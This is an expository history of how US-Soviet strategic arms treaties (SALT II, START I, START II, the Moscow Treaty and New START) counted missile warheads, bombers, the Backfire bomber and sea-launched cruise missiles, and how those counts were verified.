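Sometimes a country wanted to keep its missiles but put fewer warheads on them, which arms controllers call downloading. This was a problem for the other side because the warheads could be put back. The negotiators allowed some downloading, under conditions set out in Article III of the State Department's *START Treaty*.

Neither side could subtract more than 1,250 warheads in this way at any one time. The United States could do so on its Minuteman IIIs and two other types of missile, and the Soviet Union on its SS-N-18s and two other types. On those other types, a country could subtract no more than 500 warheads in total and no more than four per missile. If it removed more than two from each missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. ICBMs of the same type with different numbers of attributed warheads could not be deployed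 at the same base, nor could such submarine missiles be deployed in the same ocean.

In January 2005 Russia had 140 SS-19s, each attributed with six warheads, for a total of 840. If it had downloaded the whole type by one warhead, the attributed total would have fallen to 700, and Russia would have used 140 of its downloading allowance of 500. It could have kept the old platforms, each with one empty place, because only one warhead came off each missile. In a crisis it could have put the 140 warheads back, although this would have broken the treaty and taken time.

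The change would also have limited Russia's future missiles. Once a country had downloaded an ICBM type in this way, it could not give any new ICBM type more warheads than the lowest downloaded number, which in this case would have been five. This rule discouraged governments from lowering the count on old missiles while building new ones with many warheads.

The Soviet SS-N-18 received separate treatment. The 1987 summit statement had counted it at seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said they had reduced all of these missiles to three, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze assured Washington by letter that the Soviet Union had destroyed its entire stock of seven-warhead front ends. The United States agreed to count the missile at three. It also counted the four warheads removed from each SS-N-18 against the Soviet downloading allowance of 1,250 warheads, so Moscow could not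 use the whole allowance on other missiles. With the 96 launchers Russia still had in 2005, this used 384 of the 1,250.

The United States used its own downloading allowance on the Minuteman III. At three warheads each, its 500 missiles would have counted for 1,500 warheads in January 2005, but the State Department listed 1,200. This is consistent with cutting 150 missiles from three warheads to one. The treaty required a new platform for every downloaded Minuteman III but included no measures to verify that the old platforms were gone.

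### Inspectors at the missile

START I let each side inspect the other's missiles to check the number of warheads attributed to them. Each side could carry out up to ten reentry vehicle inspections a year at ICBM and submarine bases. The inspectors chose one deployed missile at the base, and its owner had to let them see the front section. The owner could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

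Inspectors checked whether missiles carried too many warheads. A missile with fewer than its attributed number was within the rules and still counted as carrying the full number. An SS-18 found with eight reentry vehicles, for example, would have counted as ten warheads. Ten inspections a year could cover only a tiny share of more than a thousand missiles, but a government that overloaded its missiles could not know which ones the inspectors would choose.

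Type numbers and occasional inspections together made it hard to cheat in any useful way. A country gained nothing by secretly loading a missile up to its attributed number, because those warheads already counted toward its total. To gain an advantage, it had to exceed that number, which for most types meant using an arrangement it had never flight-tested or testing it in view of the other side. Types whose agreed number was below the tested maximum, such as the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, were easier to cheat with, and inspections were most useful for them.

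Under this system, the warhead totals diverged from the forces actually deployed, and the gap was large by the end of START I's life. In the 2005 figures, the United States had 5,966 attributed warheads. Of these, 500 were attributed to fifty Peacekeeper ICBMs, whose silos still counted after the missiles had been removed. If the 96 converted submarine tubes counted as launchers for the Trident I, the missile they had once held, they added another 576 at the 2005 rate of six warheads per tube. Together, the silos and tubes would have made up 18 percent of the American total.

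Overcounting also gave governments less reason to load missiles with fewer warheads than their attributed number. A missile that carried four warheads but had an attributed number of eight still counted as eight unless the government used part of its downloading allowance and accepted the conditions. Both governments were nevertheless willing to accept inflated totals in the 1970s and 1980s, because a lower figure that the other side could not check would have been open to constant dispute.

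### After attribution

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, assigned no warhead numbers to missiles. The United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads each by the end of 2012, but the treaty did not define a warhead or say whether weapons in storage counted. The American government took the limit to mean warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, but each side could choose its own reading. The treaty added no inspections and relied on START I's checks, which expired three years before the deadline and measured attributed warheads, a different quantity. Both governments could therefore announce that they had met the target without showing that they had counted the same things.

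New START, in force from 2011, brought back agreed counting rules but counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of assigning a number to each missile type. Under its rules, which the State Department summarised in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a silo or submarine tube counted as deployed only when it held a missile. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of warheads, and removing a warhead reduced a country's total by one without using up a downloading allowance.

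In the first New START data exchange, in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads, compared with nearly 6,000 attributed warheads six years earlier. The retirement of older weapons explains part of the fall, but most of it came from the new rules, including a different way of counting bombers.

Without type numbers, the two sides had to exchange much more information. Every ICBM and SLBM had a unique identifier, and each side had to notify the other whenever it installed a missile in a launcher or removed one. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. On arrival they received a list of how many reentry vehicles each missile there carried, then picked one missile and counted. The count had to match the list exactly, which was a stricter check than START I's, under which any number up to the limit was acceptable.

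Test data lost much of their purpose under New START. According to PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, American negotiators at first wanted an unlimited exchange of telemetry, while the Russians saw no value in it because it would not verify any specific provision of the treaty. The Russian argument had some merit, since tests under START I had helped to establish how many warheads a new missile type would count for and how much it could lift, and New START limited neither. The two governments compromised on exchanging data from up to five launches a year.

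Counting the warheads each missile actually carried was more accurate, but it left out spare capacity. A missile that could hold eight warheads and carried four counted as four, and its owner could add the other four if the treaty collapsed. START I had restricted downloading to prevent such a reserve from building up. New START limited the reserve mainly by capping launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, which stopped either side from keeping many empty launchers ready to fill. PIR Center calls this ceiling one of the Russian delegation's major accomplishments. The ceiling did not limit empty warhead places on missiles already in their launchers, and the United States had more of these places because it had more deployed missiles.

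New START's warhead count also depended on continued inspections. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia formally barred them in August 2022, and in 2023 it suspended the treaty and stopped exchanging data. American satellites could still find Russian silos and submarines, but the United States could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried, and the treaty had no agreed number per missile type to use instead.

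## Counting bombers at a discount

New START counted every warhead on each deployed missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. A B-52H, for example, can carry twenty cruise missiles. The discount was deliberate; the United States had argued since the 1970s that a warhead on a bomber was less destabilizing than the same warhead on a missile, and that limits should reflect this.

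### Why a bomber counted for less

Pifer (2010), in *New START*, explains why bombers were counted at a discount. They take many hours to reach the other country, while an ICBM takes about half an hour, and their crews can turn back on the way. They also have to get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, which no strategic arms treaty limited. Pifer, a retired American diplomat then at the Brookings Institution, describes special treatment for bombers as a central feature of American policy for some forty years.

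The argument for the discount is that bombers are poorly suited to a first strike, which must destroy the other side's missiles before they can be launched. Radar would detect a wave of bombers long before it reached the first silo, leaving time to launch. Speed matters much less in retaliation, so bombers suit a country that intends to strike second. Counting them at a discount should therefore encourage both sides to rely less on the weapons best suited to a surprise attack.

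Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Chief of the Soviet General Staff, rejected this at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. According to the Soviet record, the University of Maryland's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), he told Paul Nitze that bombers with cruise missiles were no less destabilising than other strategic weapons. He said a bomber whose missiles flew 2,500 kilometres could strike deep inside the other side's defences and was as capable as an ICBM.

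Akhromeyev also objected that the Americans wanted to allow each side up to 350 heavy bombers, while the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer. The discount would therefore benefit the United States more. Cameron (2025) sees this as part of a wider pattern in which Reagan and George H. W. Bush reworked the idea of strategic stability to justify changes in the balance that favoured the United States. The argument about speed could still be right, but this pattern explains why the Soviets heard it as a claim for extra weapons.

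### One place under the ceiling

According to the Aerospace Corporation, the two delegations disagreed after the Vladivostok accord about how to handle cruise missiles and whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber. A cruise missile is a small, pilotless winged aircraft that flies to its target. In the American Presidency Project's text of SALT II, each heavy bomber counted as one toward the overall ceilings, the same as a missile launcher. A bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres also counted toward the limit of 1,320 MIRVed systems.

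The treaty did limit existing types such as the B-52 to twenty of these cruise missiles each. The average across all cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28, which left room for a larger aircraft later. Filling 120 places with B-52s therefore allowed 2,400 cruise missiles, while filling them with SS-18s allowed 1,200 warheads. The Soviet Union had little immediate cause for alarm, because the United States declared only three cruise-missile bombers when it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty did not count bombs or short-range missiles, only the aircraft that carried them.

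### The one-warhead bomber

START was to limit warheads directly, so the negotiators had to decide how many to count for each bomber. The United States originally wanted that number to be zero. According to the American record at the National Security Archive, Reagan offered at Reykjavik to count air-launched cruise missiles toward the limit of 6,000 but not gravity bombs or short-range attack missiles.

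Akhromeyev insisted that every bomber be counted somewhere. During the all-night session he suggested treating an aircraft armed only with bombs and short-range missiles as one launcher with one warhead, just as both sides already treated a single-warhead Minuteman. Nitze resisted at first, because this was one more than he had wanted, but then accepted the idea as long as the text made it clear. Edward Rowny, who was also in the room, instead remembered the offer as a "pleasant surprise" and entirely satisfactory, and said that it followed ideas he had discussed with two Soviet officials in September.

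The rule was a large Soviet concession. A bomber with a dozen or more nuclear bombs now counted as one warhead toward its owner's limit of 6,000.

### Ten or twenty

The counting rule for cruise missiles took longer to settle. *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (Davis, 1989) set out the American thinking for a White House meeting that June. The United States had agreed to put bomber weapons under the limit only on the understanding that both sides would "heavily" discount them. It had earlier wanted to count each cruise-missile bomber as six warheads, and now proposed ten, whatever the aircraft carried. The Soviet Union wanted to count each bomber as carrying the most missiles it could hold. Soviet negotiators said that otherwise the Americans could load dozens of missiles onto wide-bodied aircraft and declare ten.

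The difficulty of verifying bomber loads helped the American case. A ground crew can change a bomber's load quickly, and a satellite cannot see into a weapons bay. Counting a fixed number of weapons per bomber removed the need to verify the real load. The other motive appears openly in the attached policy paper. American planners had decided that keeping enough weapons to cover their target list mattered more than restricting the same Soviet capability.

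Officials disagreed about who would gain in the end. Soviet air defences were much stronger than American ones, so some feared that a rule favouring bombers would eventually favour the Soviet Union, whose aircraft would meet less resistance. Others replied that the United States was trying to get the Soviets to rely more on bombers.

By December the dispute had become the main obstacle to a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air-Launched Cruise Missiles Dispute Is Biggest Hurdle in U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1989). The Pentagon had planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers, but Congress seemed unlikely to pay for even half of them, and the military wanted more cruise missiles on its old B-52s to compensate. The Soviets wanted to count each B-52H as carrying twenty cruise missiles, while the Pentagon said the average load was ten. The choice affected about 1,000 missiles. The newspaper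 put the real ceiling under the emerging treaty at 8,500 to 9,500 weapons, not 6,000.

Article III of START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Each additional bomber of this type counted as the number of cruise missiles for which it was actually equipped. All other nuclear-armed heavy bombers counted as one warhead each. Article V capped the loads at twenty cruise missiles for an American bomber and sixteen for a Soviet one.

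So the Americans kept their discount, while the Soviets got a limit on wide-bodied aircraft and their own rule for large fleets. The two allowances were almost equal. The United States could declare 1,500 warheads for 150 bombers carrying up to 3,000 cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union could declare 1,440 for 180 bombers carrying up to 2,880. The actual fleets were less evenly matched, with bombers accounting for 2,353 American attributed warheads and 855 Soviet ones in the September 1990 data.

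The rule also depended on keeping cruise-missile bombers distinguishable from other bombers of the same type and at separate air bases. Otherwise, a country could have declared a bomber as counting for one warhead and then armed it with twenty.

### One hundred bombers

START II, which never took effect, would have ended the discount by counting each bomber at the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped to carry. The table covers a hypothetical country that has 100 bombers, each equipped for twenty long-range cruise missiles, and fills the rest of its allowance with missile warheads. The START I figures use the American numbers, and the START II figures use 3,500, the top of the range that treaty allowed.

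| | START I | START II | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Warheads counted for 100 bombers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Cruise missiles they can carry | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ceiling on all warheads | 6,000 | 3,500 | 1,550 |
| Missile warheads allowed alongside | 4,900 | 1,500 | 1,450 |
| Weapons the whole force could deliver | 6,900 | 3,500 | 3,450 |

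Under START I, the bombers would add 1,000 uncounted weapons to a force that was already very large. Under New START, they would add 1,900, which is more than the treaty's limit. That limit is less than half of START II's, yet the New START and START II forces in the table differ by only 50 weapons.

The US military soon noticed a drawback to full counting. Each B-52H would have counted as twenty warheads against a falling limit, and the Air Force also wanted its bombers for conventional wars. William Cohen, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, warned that deeper cuts might mean giving up some of the bomber force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* reports that in planning for START III, a treaty the two countries never concluded, Washington hoped to regain some of the discount through "counting-rule" relief.

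### The dispute of 2010

The Obama administration presented New START's limit of 1,550 warheads as a 30 percent cut from the Moscow Treaty's 2,200, although the American count under the Moscow Treaty included weapons stored at bomber bases.

Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, called the rule "fake" as soon as the White House announced it. A base with 22 nuclear B-52s would count as 22 weapons, and the Russian base at Engels, with 36 bombers, would count as 36, though either might store hundreds. He estimated that the United States had 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, which the rule would count as about 1,650, and that Russia had 2,600, which it would count as about 1,740. On those figures, the United States had to remove about 100 counted warheads (6 percent) to comply, and Russia about 190 (11 percent).

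Kristensen still supported the treaty because of its inspections. His sharper criticism was that countries could use the room the bomber discount left under the warhead limit to deploy more missile warheads, even though the discount was meant to move weapons off fast missiles. START I had limited this by capping missile warheads at 4,900, but New START had no such sublimit.

Critics on the right did similar arithmetic and drew a harsher conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) called the 30 percent claim false and cited a Russian news agency's report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads. It also pointed out that New START dropped START I's caps of sixteen and twenty cruise missiles per bomber, so a new Russian bomber could carry any number and still count as one warhead. It argued that an aircraft might even carry MIRVed ICBMs, and would then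 no longer have the slowness that had justified the discount.

The point about the missing caps is sound, but the warning that the treaty set no actual limit on warheads overstates the problem with bombers. Each bomber still counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia would have had to build a much larger fleet to exploit the rule on that scale.

Pifer defended the number as somewhat arbitrary but workable. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors who counted actual loads, as they did with missiles, would have found none. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that, by the same reasoning, one warhead per bomber was an overcount. It added that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. Kristensen's estimates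 instead give Russia the advantage, with 860 uncounted warheads to 450 for the United States. Part of the difference may be because the United States had moved many bomber weapons into storage away from its bases to meet the Moscow Treaty.

American negotiators had wanted to count the real weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers there. That explains why the treaty needed a fixed number per bomber, but not why the number was one. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, which he gave as the middle of the range of American and Russian loads. Neither number would have required bunker inspections.

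Russia may have had another reason to prefer a low warhead count for bombers. If bombers had counted at close to their real loads, the United States would have had to cut roughly 400 warheads elsewhere, most easily from its submarine missiles. That would have increased its lead over Russia in empty warhead places on missiles. Pifer estimated that, even under the agreed rule, the United States could return to more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months. Russia had little capacity to do the same because its missiles already carried close to their full loads.

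## The Backfire bomber and the boundary of "strategic"

Both governments accepted the aircraft in the arguments over discounts as heavy bombers, but they never agreed on whether the Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was one. SALT II did not list it, so it did not count toward the ceiling of 2,250, although every American intelligence agency thought it could reach the United States under some conditions.

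An American satellite photographed the Backfire at its factory in Kazan in August 1969, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. The bomber entered service in 1974, with two engines and wings that swung back for supersonic flight. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a study by an American air force colonel, gives its estimated weight as 270,000 pounds. That was more than twice the weight of the American FB-111, which the treaty left out, and nearly two thirds that of the B-1, which the treaty counted.

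### How far it could fly

A bomber's range depends on the mission. It flies farthest at high altitude and below the speed of sound, and burns much more fuel if it flies low or at supersonic speed to get past defences. Refuelling from a tanker aircraft extends its range, and a one-way mission can reach targets about twice as far away. According to American studies in the 1970s, the Backfire had marginal intercontinental range without refuelling, but only on a one-way flight at high altitude that ended in a third country.

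Early Backfires had a probe for refuelling in flight, and one refuelled from a tanker near Moscow in 1971, according to FAS's *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)*. But the Soviet Union had few tankers and did not build more for the Backfire. It divided the aircraft almost equally between its long-range air force and its navy, which wanted them for attacks on American aircraft carriers. Most of the air force's planes were based within range of Europe.

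The table below lists the main estimates. Its last column subtracts 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the two countries. The Soviet and Defense Intelligence Agency figures were for radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, so the table doubles them.

| Source | Total range (km) | Left after 5,500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet military, January 1976 | 4,400–4,800 | none |
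| CIA and State Department, December 1976 | about 6,530–7,690 | about 1,030–2,190 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, initial estimate | about 10,000 | about 4,500 |
| Air Force, 1976 | about 10,000 | about 4,500 |
| Known after the Cold War | about 6,800 | about 1,300 |

None of these figures reaches the 11,000 kilometres needed to cover that distance and return, so the dispute was mostly about one-way attacks, although flying from Arctic airfields would have shortened some routes. On the Air Force's figure, a Backfire could have flown deep into the United States, while on the CIA's it could have reached only the nearest part. If the Air Force was right, the Soviet Union was building a second intercontinental bomber force outside the treaty. It had 235 Backfires by 1984, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it had declared in 1979.

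### Why the estimates differed

US intelligence agencies disagreed from the start about the Backfire's role. MiGFlug's *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough* quotes a joint intelligence estimate of October 1972 in which every agency except the Air Force thought the bomber was best suited to targets in Europe and Asia. Most agencies still accepted similar range figures until the CIA lowered its own in the mid-1970s.

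Analysts measured the aircraft in satellite photographs, calculated how much fuel would fit inside, and made assumptions about the engines and how it would be flown. By the CIA's account, the earlier studies had all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space and that the engines were an improved version of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner. New intelligence, still partly secret, led the CIA to drop those assumptions. A naval officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 wrote that the answers depended largely on "the assumptions with which one starts".

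Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, fought the revision, and the quarrel reached the newspapers that August. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, defended the CIA's work to Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser. He wrote on one press attack about the arms talks, preserved in the CIA's *Reckless Concession*, that such articles made him "want to climb a wall".

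The agencies' joint estimate of December 1976 gave both ranges and recorded a narrower disagreement about the aircraft's purpose. The Defense Intelligence Agency and army intelligence accepted that the evidence showed only missions around the Soviet periphery and at sea, but they still called the Backfire a threat to the United States because of what it could do. Only the Air Force predicted that some Backfires would have American targets.

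The CIA was much closer to the truth. Western reference works that Croker used put the Backfire's fuel load at about 150,000 pounds, or 68 tonnes. In 1992, a Tupolev fact sheet gave the real figure as 54 tonnes. Bill Sweetman, a British aviation writer, had worked out 50 tonnes in the 1970s from a grainy magazine photograph. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which did the analysis for the CIA, later told him that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. This allegation is one man's recollection, passed on second-hand.

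The Soviet figure was also of limited use. When Kissinger asked in Moscow how far the aircraft could fly at high altitude and subsonic speed, a Soviet general only repeated the official "maximum operational" radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. That radius may have been accurate for a low-altitude combat mission, but it did not answer the question.

### From Vladivostok to the cruise missile

The statement published at Vladivostok in November 1974 did not mention bombers. Immediately afterwards, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and the most influential critic of SALT, objected. Kissinger then told senators that the question was still open and let the American delegation in Geneva raise it. In early 1975 the American draft treaty included the Backfire, while the Soviet draft did not.

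Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation, thought the demand to count the Backfire was hopeless. Under a fixed total, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap another missile launcher or bomber for every Backfire it counted. By 1979 it already had to remove about 250 launchers and bombers to reach the limit of 2,250.

By 1976 the United States had a new weapon that the Soviet Union wanted to limit, the long-range cruise missile, and Washington tried to trade limits on it for limits on the Backfire. In *National Security Council Meeting on SALT*, Scowcroft (1976) summarised for Ford the opening offer for Kissinger's trip to Moscow that January. The offer exempted Backfires built before October 1977 and counted later ones. Ships with long-range cruise missiles would count toward the limit of 1,320 MIRVed systems.

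Brezhnev rejected this. According to the State Department record, he complained that the Americans wanted to limit arms "that are not strategic arms at all" while legalising new strategic systems of their own. Kissinger described his reply in a cable home, published as *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger*. He pointed out that the radius the Soviets claimed for the Backfire was close to the 2,500-kilometre range that Washington proposed to allow for cruise missiles on surface ships, which the United States was willing to limit. The comparison was loose, since a bomber's radius allows for the return flight and a missile's range is one-way. He then offered a separate agreement that would limit the Soviet Union to 275 Backfires through 1982, in return for a limit of 25 American ships with cruise missiles.

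Soviet leaders would not accept a limit on the Backfire. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, told Kissinger that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, would never agree to count the bomber because it had been presented to them as a weapon for attacks around the Soviet periphery. The Pentagon also had doubts. Ford's next proposal put the Backfire and cruise missiles in a three-year side agreement, with a freeze on Backfire production. The Soviets rejected that too, and Ford gave up on a treaty before the 1976 election.

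### The statement of June 1979

President Carter's officials stopped trying to count the Backfire. Harold Brown cared far more about protecting the American cruise missile and wanted to keep the two issues apart. In September 1977 Gromyko offered a letter of assurances instead, and the two governments argued for almost two years about what it should contain.

Brezhnev handed Carter a statement on the Tu-22M Backfire in Vienna on 16 June 1979. In the text from the American Presidency Project, the Soviet Union calls the aircraft a medium-range bomber and says it does not intend to give the plane the ability to operate at intercontinental distances. It promises not to increase the bomber's radius enough to reach the United States, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and not to raise production above "the present rate".

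The statement did not give that rate. Carter asked the Soviets to confirm that it was 30 aircraft a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The argument lasted into the next day, when Brezhnev agreed to the number and called it another Soviet concession. The published record adds his confirmation in a separate sentence. It also gives Carter's reply that the United States was entering SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the treaty's obligations. Vance signed this record, but no Soviet signature appears on it.

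Carter also told Brezhnev that any significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement. The Soviets answered that American interpretations did not bind them. The United States kept the right to build a similar bomber, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already dismissed the idea.

Senators found the Backfire issue easier to explain to voters than almost anything else in the treaty. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II on condition that Moscow explicitly agree that Brezhnev's statements were legally binding. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half of one. A draft report from the Armed Services Committee called the Soviet statement false because it promised not to give the Backfire capabilities the aircraft already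 had. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator who supported the treaty, wondered whether a 31st or 32nd Backfire in a year would justify withdrawing from it. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so the Foreign Relations Committee's condition never took effect.

### Capability or intended use

The Joint Chiefs held that a treaty should count what a weapon can do, because a government can change its plans much faster than its aircraft. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee applied this reasoning to Brezhnev's promises, arguing that they would mean nothing in a war, when the Soviet Union would use whatever it had. The panel estimated that some 400 Backfires in 1985 would add 25 to 30 percent to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver.

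The negotiators had followed the capability principle for missiles, as at the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk fields. Leaving out the Backfire was an exception that benefited the Soviet Union.

Counting by capability would have brought in more than the Backfire, since 75 American FB-111s were also outside the count. The United States also had a large tanker fleet, which the Soviet Union lacked, so American officials had wanted refuelling kept out of the discussion and left it out of their first estimates of the Backfire's range. Brown's staff would have counted the Backfire only if Moscow did not reopen the question of American aircraft based near Soviet borders, and they expected Moscow to do so.

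The argument from use was supported by better evidence than Brezhnev's word. Croker reports that American agencies agreed that the aircraft were going to units assigned to Europe and the sea. Deliveries to those units continued in the following years. Bombers sent on one-way flights after a missile attack would also have added little, since Soviet missiles already covered the important American targets several times over. Croker, who had spoken to officials on both sides of the argument, thought the Senate should approve the treaty despite the Backfire.

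Intended use is a poor basis for a counting rule unless it leaves some physical trace. SALT II relied on physical features for two other aircraft. It exempted the Tupolev-142, a relative of the Tupolev-95 heavy bomber, as long as the aircraft remained fitted for hunting submarines. It also gave the Soviet Union six months to alter the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers, so that satellites could see that they could no longer serve as heavy bombers. Backfires fitted with long-range cruise missiles would also have counted as heavy bombers under the treaty, whatever the Soviet Union meant to do with them.

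### Counting aircraft instead of measuring range

The production cap did not depend on settling the range dispute. All Backfires came from one known factory, and the United States could use satellites to count new aircraft there and at the bases that received them. Range depended on the insides of fuel tanks and engines, which satellites could not photograph, and on how the crew flew. Vance doubted that the United States could verify a ban on improving range or payload, although he was confident that it would notice Backfires training with tankers.

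The cap was still hard for American analysts to check, partly because they disagreed over whether a larger factory meant more aircraft or just more room for repairs. In 1983 some feared that production had passed 30 a year, which led to the study released as the CIA's *Backfire Production From 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR*. It estimated output for the year to July 1983 at 30.5 aircraft. An excess of half an aircraft is too small to show that the Soviet Union broke its promise, and a disagreement of that size was far easier to manage than one over thousands of kilometres of range.

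The cap did little to slow Soviet production, since it let the factory keep working at its existing rate and build about 195 more aircraft before SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985. It did not affect the aircraft already in service. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless considered it the most important of the constraints.

START I took a similar approach in July 1991. The Tu-22M stayed out of the treaty's totals, and the Soviet Union made a separate declaration that was politically but not legally binding. It promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental capability, including through in-flight refuelling, and to keep no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The declaration limited the number in service rather than the number built each year, so inaccurate estimates of annual output no longer mattered. The Soviet Union and then Russia built just under 500 Backfires before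 production ended in 1993, so the combined limit of 500 did not require either country to give up any.

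## Sea-launched cruise missiles and parallel declarations

The Soviet promise about the Backfire was one of two political declarations that accompanied START I. The other, which both governments made in identical words, covered long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. By then the two sides had swapped arguments. American officials had wanted to count the Backfire based on its capabilities, while Soviet officials now wanted to limit a weapon that the United States said was not strategic.

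The Tomahawk was a cruise missile small enough to fit in a submarine's torpedo tube. Its nuclear version could fly 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres and might have been accurate enough to destroy a missile silo. START I counted nuclear cruise missiles of that range at a discount if bombers carried them, but did not count those carried at sea.

### Why the usual counts failed

*Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), traced the missiles' path from factory to ship to look for a choke point, a place that every missile had to pass through and where inspectors could watch. Ballistic missiles usually have one, such as the plant that joins the first-stage motor to the upper stages. American inspectors monitored such a plant at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles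 with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. OTA found no equivalent for sea-launched cruise missiles. Their factories might look like any other light industry, and ordinary trucks could carry them away. A test missile could fly laps over a remote site when no satellite could observe it.

The INF Treaty also banned ground-launched cruise missiles, and that ban was much easier to verify because it covered both conventional and nuclear versions and required both sides to destroy the launchers. The US Navy would not give up its conventional Tomahawks, which it used in the 1991 Gulf War. They had much the same body as the nuclear version and differed mostly in the front section, which held the warhead and guidance system.

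Satellites could count the ships and their launch hatches, but the number of hatches gave little indication of how many nuclear missiles were aboard. One American launcher, used on cruisers and destroyers, had 61 cells, each able to hold a nuclear Tomahawk, a conventional one or an anti-aircraft missile. A ceiling on launchers low enough to meaningfully limit nuclear missiles would therefore also have weakened the ships' defences.

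Counting a fixed number of missiles per ship, as START counted ten warheads per bomber, would have avoided inspections. The number was hard to choose because nuclear missiles usually made up only a very small part of a ship's load. The United States planned to have about 190 ships and submarines that could fire Tomahawks, so raising the fixed number by one would have added about 190 missiles to the American total.

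Counting the missiles a ship actually carried required inspectors to go aboard, which conflicted with the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that any ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy helped its ships visit countries where such weapons were unpopular. New Zealand had already closed its ports to American ships that might be carrying them. The Navy also worried that inspectors would learn how its submarines stayed quiet and where its ships were vulnerable.

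### From a temporary ban to a refusal

After Kissinger's 1976 offer to limit ships with long-range cruise missiles failed, a short protocol to the SALT II treaty barred both countries from deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on land-based or sea-based launchers. Both could still develop and flight-test these weapons, as long as the missiles did not carry multiple independently targetable warheads.

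The ban was due to expire at the end of 1981 and, like the rest of SALT II, never took legal effect. It would have done little to constrain the US Navy, since OTA dates the first deployment of the nuclear Tomahawk to 1983. The Soviet Union followed with a similar missile, the SS-N-21, in 1987.

In START, Soviet negotiators asked for a binding limit on sea-launched cruise missiles. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) summarised the Soviet argument that limits on other long-range weapons might become meaningless if the number of these new missiles could grow freely. The Soviet government also maintained that both sides could verify a limit. The United States answered that the missiles were not strategic weapons and that no one could verify a limit.

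The American answer was partly self-interested. The United States could put nuclear Tomahawks on both surface ships and submarines, while the Soviet Union had put the SS-N-21 on only a few submarines. OTA also noted that some American officials opposed any limits, so a reliable method of verification would not have changed their minds.

Verification had to be stricter if a small number of missiles could do serious harm. Some American analysts feared that a few dozen Soviet cruise missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, could destroy command posts just before a larger attack. Others thought this implausible because a cruise missile fired from 500 miles away would take about an hour to arrive, while a submarine's ballistic missiles could strike from farther off within 15 minutes. If the first group was right, a useful treaty would have needed verification that could detect cheating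 on a very small scale, and OTA judged that no plausible system could do so reliably.

### A warhead on the Slava

The Soviet government proposed a joint experiment to test whether scientists could detect nuclear warheads on ships. Cochran (1989), a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, complained that Washington had reluctantly agreed to such work at the December 1987 summit but had done nothing since. His group arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead, despite the American government's opposition.

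On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let the scientists aboard the cruiser Slava, off Yalta in the Black Sea. Their hosts told them that the ship's only nuclear weapon was a cruise missile in one of the launch tubes on deck. The tests relied on the radioactivity of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which are used in nuclear warheads and emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that measures those energies precisely can identify the material as well as detect its radioactivity.

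*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) describes how an American team placed a portable germanium detector on the launch tube, directly above the warhead, and took readings for 24 minutes in all. The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second there, 36 on the adjacent empty tube and 11 on the open deck about 27 metres away. The gamma-ray energies showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

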